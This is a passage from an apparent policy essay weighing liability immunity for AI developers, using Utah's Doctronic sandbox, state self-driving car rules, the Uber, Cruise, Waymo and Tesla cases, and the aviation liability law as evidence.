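A court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A sandbox participant that breaches such a requirement in the AI Act could therefore avoid a fine while the breach still helps an injured person win her case.

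However, the directive may not cover every sandbox test, because a developer is not liable under it for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. An early prototype could therefore be excluded, while a system that a hospital already uses on patients would probably be covered. People hurt by an excluded prototype would have to rely on national negligence law.

Developers also have a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered. Suppose an AI tool recommends a dose that is dangerous for patients with a rare genetic condition. The developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer's own engineers knew, so a published study describing the danger would normally defeat the defence even if nobody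 at the company had read it.

The relevant period continues after the product goes on sale, for as long as the developer controls the product. Developers usually keep control when customers reach a model over the internet and the developer can update it. If scientists discover the danger a year after release and the developer leaves the product unchanged, the defence does not cover later injuries. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

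When the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss. It may succeed more often for AI than for simpler products, because nobody can fully predict how a large model will behave. But a developer that could have found the fault with an established test will struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable. Sandboxes could narrow the defence further if governments publish the faults found in them, because every company could then learn from the others' tests.

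### How a waiver can weaken a lawsuit

One objection is that courts also use regulators' rules to decide what counts as reasonable care. Many American courts treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence, and some treat it as proof. If an agency waives the law, an injured person may lose that evidence even though she keeps her right to sue.

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who then has a serious bleed. Without the agreement, her lawyer could tell the jury that the company was prescribing unlawfully. The agreement lets the company reply that Utah authorised the renewals, reviewed its safety plan and received its monthly reports, which a jury could reasonably take as a sign of care. The lawyer might still argue that the company broke the law, because the licensing division promised only not to enforce it, but that argument is much weaker.

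The agreement also gives an injured patient evidence, because it contains a detailed written plan. If the AI skipped a check for drug interactions that Doctronic had promised to make, she could present the promise as the standard the company should have met. The waiver therefore does the most harm to patients who are injured when the company follows an inadequate plan. A state could reduce this problem by declaring that participation in a sandbox is not evidence of reasonable care.

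Test results may influence juries too. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The figure fell to 49 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. An error rate published by a sandbox could also change how jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI, or a company that leaves one unsupervised.

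### Harms too rare for a pilot to find

Another objection is statistical. If each renewal has probability *r* of causing a serious injury, the chance that a pilot of *n* renewals includes at least one such injury is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the first 250 patients, the 1,250 whose renewals physicians check in full, the 2,317 requests through September, and a much larger trial. It counts one renewal per patient or request.

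| Renewals in the pilot | Chance of at least one injury if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 2% |
| 1,250 | 71% | 12% |
| 2,317 | 90% | 21% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A system that seriously injured one patient in 10,000 would therefore probably complete Utah's first two phases without injuring anyone. If it then handled a million renewals a year, it would injure about 100 people a year. The real pilot is even less informative than the table suggests, because physicians stop some bad renewals during the first phase. Doctronic also has to report only the injuries it becomes aware of, and a hospital treating a patient for a bleed may not know that an AI renewed her prescription.

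Supporters can reply that a small pilot limits how many people a dangerous system can hurt and can reveal common faults, such as an AI ignoring drug interactions. They can also point out that keeping lawsuits matters most for harms a pilot is too small to find. The state might first learn of such a harm from an injured patient's claim, and the contract requires Doctronic to include any legal action in its final report.

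## What states offered self-driving companies, and whether the companies came

American states have competed for self-driving car companies for about a decade, which gives a much longer record than Utah's experiment with prescriptions. They competed mainly by requiring fewer permits and reports, and barely changed the rules for lawsuits by injured people.

### What three states required

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed the first of two executive orders in August 2015. The order set four rules for test programmes, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer. The developer had to authorise the car's operator, who needed a driving licence and had to be able to direct the car if it needed help. The owner had to file proof of financial responsibility, usually insurance. In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation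 advertised that otherwise "there are no special permits or licensing required".

Ducey's second order, in March 2018, let companies run cars with nobody inside if they first told the state in writing that the cars met its requirements. A car had to stop or reach another safe condition if its driving system failed, and the state could suspend or revoke permission if a company broke the law, according to the U.S. Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center. Police could cite the company for a traffic violation even if no one was at the wheel, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

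A 2021 Arizona statute made much of this permanent and stopped cities from adding requirements. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813* summary also says that a driverless car that injures someone must stop at or near the scene and stay there until the company has contacted the police and passed on its details. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 would probably have broken that rule in Arizona.

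California requires a permit even for testing with a safety driver. Companies must report collisions and "disengagements", when a human takes over from the system, and the state publishes the disengagement reports every year. Since April 2018, its rules have also allowed tests without a driver, under a separate permit. A robotaxi company must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Norman, who prefers Arizona's approach, complains that companies have waited more than two years to start a service after proposing it.

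Texas began with even fewer controls than Arizona and has since added some. Its 2017 law barred state agencies from regulating how self-driving vehicles operated. A 2025 law lifted that ban, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a driver.

Texas's authorisation for self-driving vehicles is easier to get than to take away. A company declares that its vehicles are insured and can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure, and it gives the emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page. If the department decides that a vehicle endangers the public, it must give the company time to correct the problem before suspending the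 authorisation. A company that loses its authorisation can request a hearing, and gets the authorisation back automatically if the hearing does not take place within 60 days.

| | Arizona | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a driverless taxi service | Company files a statement that its cars meet the rules | Staged permits, plus the utilities commission's requirements | Company files a statement and receives an authorisation |
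| Insurance | Whatever state law requires for the vehicle | $5 million | The legal minimum for the vehicle's type and use |
| Reports | Minimal | Collisions, test miles and disengagements | Collisions, as for other vehicles, and changes to the company's statement |
| Injured people's lawsuits | Still allowed | Still allowed | Still allowed |

### Immunity for other people's changes

Some states granted immunity, but only in narrow circumstances. The Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* (2013) protects a carmaker when someone else converts its vehicle into a self-driving one or modifies self-driving equipment the carmaker installed. Suppose a start-up fits its own driving system to an ordinary Ford, and the system steers the car into a cyclist. The cyclist can still sue the start-up, but she cannot recover damages from Ford unless the defect was already there when Ford built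 the car.

The same section protects suppliers of self-driving equipment from claims over other people's modifications. It also protects mechanics from product liability suits over repairs if they followed the manufacturer's specifications. Under these rules, the claim goes to the company that made the dangerous change, so an injured person loses little unless that company cannot pay. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* supports protecting carmakers from claims over systems that others install, but argues against broad new statutes to shield autonomous vehicle makers.

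In contrast, Michigan made carmakers' responsibility for their own self-driving fleets more explicit, even though it was trying to attract the car industry. The *Michigan Vehicle Code* requires a manufacturer in the state's programme for such fleets to insure every vehicle and accept liability whenever the driving system is at fault for an incident, within the limits of the state's insurance law.

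No state appears to have barred injured people from suing a self-driving developer over a crash its system caused. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) reviewed state legislation and found that most of it did not change liability standards. Colorado's 2017 law expressly leaves liability to existing state, federal and common law. By late 2024, 35 states had laws on self-driving vehicles. FBT Gibbons' *AV Compliance Is Still a State-by-State Slog for Now* lists their requirements, including $1 million to $5 million of insurance in several states, but lists no general immunity for developers.

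The wording of some laws could still lead to disputes in court. Texas now treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator, but software cannot pay damages. A company might argue that it was not driving and so cannot be negligent as a driver. But under the law, traffic citations go to the vehicle's owner or the authorised company, and a claim that the system was defective is still possible.

### Uber leaves San Francisco

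In December 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber's self-driving cars off the streets of San Francisco because the company refused to apply for permits. The next day, Uber announced that it was moving the cars to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey had courted the company and welcomed it "with open arms and wide open roads", according to NHPR's *Arizona Governor Helped Make State 'Wild West' For Driverless Cars*. The timing leaves little doubt that the permit rule caused the move. But Uber could still be sued in Arizona, and it later settled with the family of a woman whom one of its cars killed in Tempe.

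Google's cars were already driving around Phoenix when Uber arrived, and Ford and General Motors had projects nearby. By March 2018, Arizona had more than 600 self-driving cars from companies including Waymo, Intel, Uber and General Motors, according to The Next Web's *States are competing to get autonomous vehicles on the road* (2018).

Companies that wanted to learn how to run a paid service also had a good reason to start in Arizona rather than California. Waymo began charging for rides in a Phoenix suburb in December 2018, with a human in the driver's seat of most cars. That month, Zoox received the first California permit to carry passengers in self-driving cars, but Marchant and Bazzi note that the permit required backup drivers and prohibited fares.

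Tesla's choices point the same way. California expects companies to log test miles and earn a series of permits before they run a commercial driverless taxi service. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles there in 2025 and only 562 since 2016, CBT News reported. Texas's register listed Tesla's robotaxi company as authorised on the first day the state's new rules applied, according to the trade publication EVMagz. Tesla also has its headquarters in Texas, so the rules may not be the only reason for its choices.

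The evidence is clearest for lorries, because California banned self-driving vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds until April 2026. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, even though several companies that develop driverless lorries are based there. This shows that a ban drives testing elsewhere, but not that every reduction in paperwork attracts companies.

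California has now lifted the ban while tightening its rules for all self-driving vehicles. Companies must begin with safety drivers, and a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. An executive at Kodiak AI, a driverless trucking company, welcomed the new rules. If truck developers now return to California, that will suggest that the ban mattered more than the burden of permits in keeping them away. If they stay in Texas, either the permits matter too or the companies have settled there.

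### Why so many companies stayed in California

Developers kept testing in California under its rules. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) counted 48 company reports for the latest year and a fourfold rise in test miles, from about 500,000. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021) reported that more than 50 companies held California testing permits in 2021. Norman counted 13 companies that had obtained Arizona's permission by 2025. Permit counts overstate activity, since Tesla held a permit without using it, but the gap between the two states is large.

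The same companies often tested in both California and Arizona. Waymo's test miles in California fell from about 636,000 in 2016 to 353,000 in 2017, the year it opened a trial passenger service near Phoenix, so it may have shifted some of its driving to Arizona. But in 2018 it drove nearly 1.3 million test miles in California, twice as many as in 2016. Arizona's light reporting rules produce too little data to make the same comparison there, which makes it harder to judge how well those rules worked.

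California's total test mileage also depends heavily on a few companies. It was more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2023, fell to about 4.5 million the next year (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025), and recovered to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). Cruise pulled its cars off the road just before the low year began, which probably explains part of the fall. Lighter regulation cannot explain the recovery, because the state did not overhaul its rules until 2026. These totals cover only vehicles under testing permits, not commercial services.

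One reason for companies to stay in a state is that their engineers work there. Waymo, Uber and Cruise tested in California and Pennsylvania partly because they had operations there, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*. When a company tests near its laboratory, the engineers who wrote the software can examine a fault the same day. Big cities also provide difficult traffic and many potential customers. Mild weather and well-maintained roads help explain why companies preferred Arizona or California to a snowy state, but not why they would choose Arizona over California, since both states have them.

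Governing's *Regulatory Landscapes Determine Paths for AV Futures* reports why Nuro, a California company that makes self-driving delivery vehicles, launched a service in Houston. Katie Stevens, Nuro's head of state and local policy, said that Texas explicitly authorised self-driving vehicles and offered a path to commercial use. She also mentioned the flat land, about 6,200 miles of roads and a diverse customer base. Nuro considers whether a state is open to deployment when it chooses a site, but many states would qualify, so it then has to choose between them for other reasons.

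Pittsburgh attracted Uber in 2016 despite its winters. Pennsylvania required little more than a safety report that most companies already prepared for the federal government. But the city's mayor, William Peduto, reportedly said that companies wanted clear rules and officials with experience of the technology, which Pittsburgh had gained through years of testing near Carnegie Mellon University. A strict permit system can also be clear, so companies that want clarity will not necessarily choose the state with the fewest rules.

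At the other extreme, New York required a police escort for every test and charged the developer for it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Striking a Balance* (2017) calculated that Waymo would have paid about $2 million, or more than $3 a mile, to drive its 2016 California miles under New York's rules. Eno, a transport research group, still concluded that state laws do not by themselves attract or deter developers, because one carmaker had come to New York. One company is weak evidence for that. Rules this expensive probably did keep most companies away, even if the smaller differences between California's and Arizona's rules mattered less than access to engineers and customers.

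### Comparing states properly

To separate the effect of a law from these other attractions, researchers would need to follow testing in many states before and after their rules changed. *An exploratory analysis on city characteristics likely to affect autonomous vehicle legislation* (Alnajjar, Ozbay and Iftekhar, 2023) uses similar data, covering 29 urban areas in 23 states from 2011 to 2018, but examines which places were likely to adopt laws allowing tests. Adoption was more likely where output per person, electric vehicle use and freeway travel were higher.

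Their result shows why simple comparisons mislead. Rich areas with busy freeways would attract self-driving companies even without a special law. If such places also tend to pass the laws, a count of companies will overstate the laws' effect. *Future of AI Is in the States* proposes that future research use differences between states to study the effects of AI policy.

### Did Britain's sandbox attract investors?

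Better statistical evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 for companies with new financial products. It gave each company restricted permission to test on a limited number of customers and a case officer to guide it through the rules. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the 118 companies accepted into the sandbox raised more money afterward.

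The companies entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so Cornelli and colleagues could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. Companies raised about 15 percent more, or roughly $700,000, over the two years after entry. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave almost the same figure. After entry, a company's chance of raising any money rose by half. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

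The authority chose companies with innovative products, and investors might have backed many of them anyway. The first comparison reduces this problem because all its companies eventually passed the selection. The second matched companies by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, which are weak indicators of product quality.

Entry seems to have helped partly because investors treated acceptance as a sign of quality. Funding rose most in the first two quarters, before the market could have learned much from the tests, and the gain was larger for small and young companies. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

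If selection is what reassures investors, Texas and Arizona should not expect the same benefit from letting companies certify themselves. Utah's sandbox is a closer match, since the state examines each applicant and negotiates an agreement. Even there, more funding for participants might not mean more investment overall, because investors may have moved money from companies outside the sandbox. The British sandbox did increase the share of investors from abroad, so some of the money may have been new to the country. But the authority offered supervised permission and advice, so the results cannot show how investors would respond to immunity from lawsuits.

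### The shield that no state tried

Immunity could plausibly bring more self-driving cars. Marchant and Bazzi consider manufacturers' fear of liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. A self-driving car can see in the dark and react faster than a person, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers could therefore pay more in damages even if the number of crashes fell.

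Marchant and Bazzi describe a motorcyclist who hit a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police report blamed only him, but he sued General Motors, and the company settled. They doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the car.

It is harder to tell how much deployment such cases prevent. Several manufacturers postponed their plans around 2019, and Marchant and Bazzi attribute this partly to concern about juries. But the explanation they report is uncertainty about how safe the cars had to be and how to prove it. Immunity would not have settled either question for regulators or nervous passengers.

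Self-driving companies came to Arizona, Texas and California, and Doctronic came to Utah, while injured people could still sue them. Lighter permitting drew some of the self-driving projects, most clearly when another state had blocked them. Immunity might have brought others, or brought the same ones sooner, but no state offered it, so its separate effect is almost untested.

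## What self-driving test programmes show about care

The record of self-driving companies shows how they behaved under light and strict supervision while injured people could still sue. The two best-documented failures are Uber's in Arizona and Cruise's in California. Waymo operated in both states.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system and put an employee at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

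The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The table, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
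|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
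| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company knew that they did. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

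The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard so that a false alarm would not make the car stop violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car gave her no warning. When the second ended, the software could not prevent the crash within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

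### The precautions Uber gave up

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

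After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. When it resumed testing nine months later, both systems ran together. Uber could therefore have kept the emergency braking, though this would have required some engineering work and probably a delay.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one employee had watched the road and another had recorded how the system behaved. To put more cars on the road, Uber gave both jobs to one operator after installing a tablet that made the recording easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

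The lone operator in Tempe spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, though her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. She had completed the route 73 times before. The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

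Uber had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

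### Would a permit have prevented it?

Arizona did not ask companies that tested with a person in the car to submit a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require one that addressed inattentive operators in particular, and have experts review it before testing began. By November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its requirements. In *The Wild, Wild West*, a law review note on the case, DeArman also blamed the state for inviting an immature technology without much forethought, and proposed that the legislature create a task force to regulate the industry.

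But Uber was also testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto, and all its Volvos of that model ran the same software. According to the NTSB, the conditions of California's permit included operator training, active monitoring of the car and earlier testing in controlled conditions. The NTSB's list does not include a second operator or a working emergency brake. The same crash might therefore have happened in San Francisco under a state permit.

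Pennsylvania wrote more specific guidance in July 2018, and state officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A company testing above 25 miles per hour must use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. It must also explain how it will deal with fatigue and inattention. Applying is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by late 2019, and officials sent every application back for more information before approving it. Uber would have had to consider the weaknesses that mattered in Tempe to complete such an application.

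However, nobody had shown that such rules reduce crashes. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had compared the safety results of different states' regulations. It also cited the criticism that a company can lower the number of disengagements it reports to California each year by letting the system keep driving in situations where a more cautious company would have it stop.

### What followed Herzberg's death

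*Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on terms their lawyer did not reveal. The NTSB's findings came 20 months later, and federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This narrow shield lets a company cooperate with investigators without giving plaintiffs a report they can use as evidence, but plaintiffs can still sue and gather evidence in other ways. Uber gave the NTSB detailed data about the trip.

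Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later, Governor Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*). Arizona could do this even though it had let Uber start without a permit. In May, Uber closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*).

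The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and did not explain why. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because, with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

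The criminal penalty therefore fell on someone who could have watched the road but could not have restored the second operator or the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. To make Uber change its decisions to remove them, criminal law had to reach the people who made those decisions.

Uber changed its safety practices after the fatal crash in Arizona. It created a separate safety department and hired an experienced safety manager to lead it. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, limited speed to 25 miles per hour, and used an alarm that sounded if the employee at the wheel looked away for several seconds. It made these changes during a federal investigation, after losing access to Arizona's roads and after settling with the family, so the settlement was probably not the main reason for them.

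In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reports that the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, and that Uber invested $400 million in Aurora. Investors had agreed to the higher valuation a year after Herzberg's death, so the crash alone does not explain the fall in value or the sale.

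### Cruise under a strict permit system

In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Six weeks later, in October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video, then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that staff had tried to play the whole recording, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. They also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud,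 although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, although the company later admitted filing a false report. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the first impact. Cruise paid the firm, so it was not a neutral judge of the company's motives, but its account suggests that Cruise worried more about publicity than about the pedestrian's lawsuit. If that account is right, immunity from lawsuits would not have made Cruise more candid.

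California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Arizona had much looser rules but took only eight days to suspend Uber after one of its cars killed someone. The death was known at once, whereas the California DMV first had to find out about the dragging. A permit system depends on what companies report, and the DMV had no independent way to learn what had happened.

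The suspension still hurt Cruise far more than any fine did. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The utilities commission's $112,500 penalty brought the public penalties to about $2.1 million. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business would still need, so the crash was probably not its only reason.

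### Waymo under the same rules

Waymo worked under the same rules as Uber in Arizona and Cruise in San Francisco. It has had no failure like theirs, and by its own figures, its cars crash much less often than human drivers. By early 2019, it was the only company with California's permission to test without anyone in the car.

Waymo's better record under the same rules suggests that a company's own habits matter a great deal. Money does not obviously explain the difference. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but Uber and General Motors could also have afforded a second operator or more thorough testing of what a car does after a collision.

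Waymo has had problems too. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On another freeway, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

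The DMV used the permit system more precisely here than when it suspended Cruise. It acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and left Waymo's service on city streets running. The order also led Waymo to pause freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

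Because companies run much the same software everywhere, strict oversight in one state can protect people in another. Comparing crash rates in Arizona and California would therefore understate the effect of California's oversight, since Arizona gets part of the benefit without imposing similar oversight itself.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two recalls on November 20, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can often correct with a software update. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane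 defect, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Another fix is also in doubt. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. A year later, the federal vehicle safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update clearly did not solve the problem, but the count does not prove that it made no difference, since Waymo's fleet has grown and people may be watching for the fault more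 closely. A regulator that relied on Waymo's low crash rate would have missed both faults, because neither had led to a reported collision.

### The jury verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and brakes while a person remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla could sell it without the permits that driverless taxis need in California. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on the system. The NTSB, which cannot order carmakers to make changes, recommended that six of them detect inattentive drivers more effectively.

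In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he accepted blame. Tesla argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

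In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and said it would appeal. During the lawsuit, an expert for the plaintiffs also recovered data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find. Tesla said this was an honest mistake.

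The verdict changed how Tesla handled lawsuits, and the company settled at least two other Autopilot cases within weeks. Any resulting change to the product is harder to find. The largest earlier product change, a December 2023 recall of about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, followed a federal investigation. In December 2025, California's DMV ruled that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing early in 2026. The verdict may have contributed, but the regulator's deadline is the simpler explanation.

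Delay limits what a verdict can do. The Miami jury ruled more than six years after the crash, by which time Tesla had revised its software many times. A verdict can still influence future decisions by raising what every carmaker expects to pay, but that effect would appear in design meetings and insurance premiums, where outsiders can rarely see it.

### What immunity would have changed

Uber and Cruise made serious mistakes while people could sue them, so liability was not enough to prevent those mistakes. The fear of a lawsuit may still have prevented other crashes, but nobody records crashes that didn't happen.

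Uber's unwatched camera footage suggests one reason. Suppose reviewing it regularly would have cost $100,000 a year, and a death would cost $10 million in damages. The reviews would have paid for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point. On these invented but plausible figures, Uber had a financial reason to watch the footage but did not act on it. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacent operators, and damages cannot make a company guard against a risk it overlooks. The optimistic developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has the same problem. Requiring Uber to explain in a permit application how it would keep its operators attentive would at least have drawn its attention to the risk.

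Uber and Cruise probably had more to fear from losing access to the roads than from paying damages, so immunity from lawsuits might have made them only slightly less careful. It would have hurt the victims much more, because the San Francisco pedestrian and Herzberg's family could have received no compensation.

Tesla, by contrast, needed no permit to sell Autopilot, and federal regulators took years to obtain changes, so more of the pressure on it came from lawsuits. Most companies that release a chatbot or an AI agent also need no permit, so there is none for an agency to suspend. Immunity would probably reduce their care more than a driverless taxi company's, unless legislators also gave a regulator the power to stop them.

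## What happened when other industries were shielded

Immunity for AI developers is almost untested, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Lawmakers have limited lawsuits over small aircraft, car crashes, medical mistakes and defective products, and economists have counted the accidents that followed. Accidents fell after some of these laws and rose after others, partly because the laws protected different people.

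### When pilots and owners lost the right to sue

In the early 1980s, American makers of small aircraft faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year, some over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against the manufacturer of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. About two-thirds of the country's small aircraft were already that old, so the law applied to them immediately.

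Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, asked whether pilots and owners then became more careful. As in Shavell's model, care depends on who pays for a crash, but here both the manufacturer and the owner can help prevent one. Suppose a crash costs $1 million and each would pay half. An extra inspection costs the owner $600 and lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000. It prevents $1,000 of expected loss but saves the owner only $500, so he skips it. A design improvement with the same effect costs the manufacturer $300 and saves it $500, so the manufacturer makes the improvement.

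If the manufacturer becomes immune before it designs the plane, the owner pays for the inspection but the manufacturer drops the improvement, and the plane is no safer. If immunity begins 18 years after the sale, the improvement is already in the plane, and the inspection makes it safer still. Any effect of the 1994 law on the safety of these older planes therefore comes from what owners and pilots did, because manufacturers could no longer change how they had built them.

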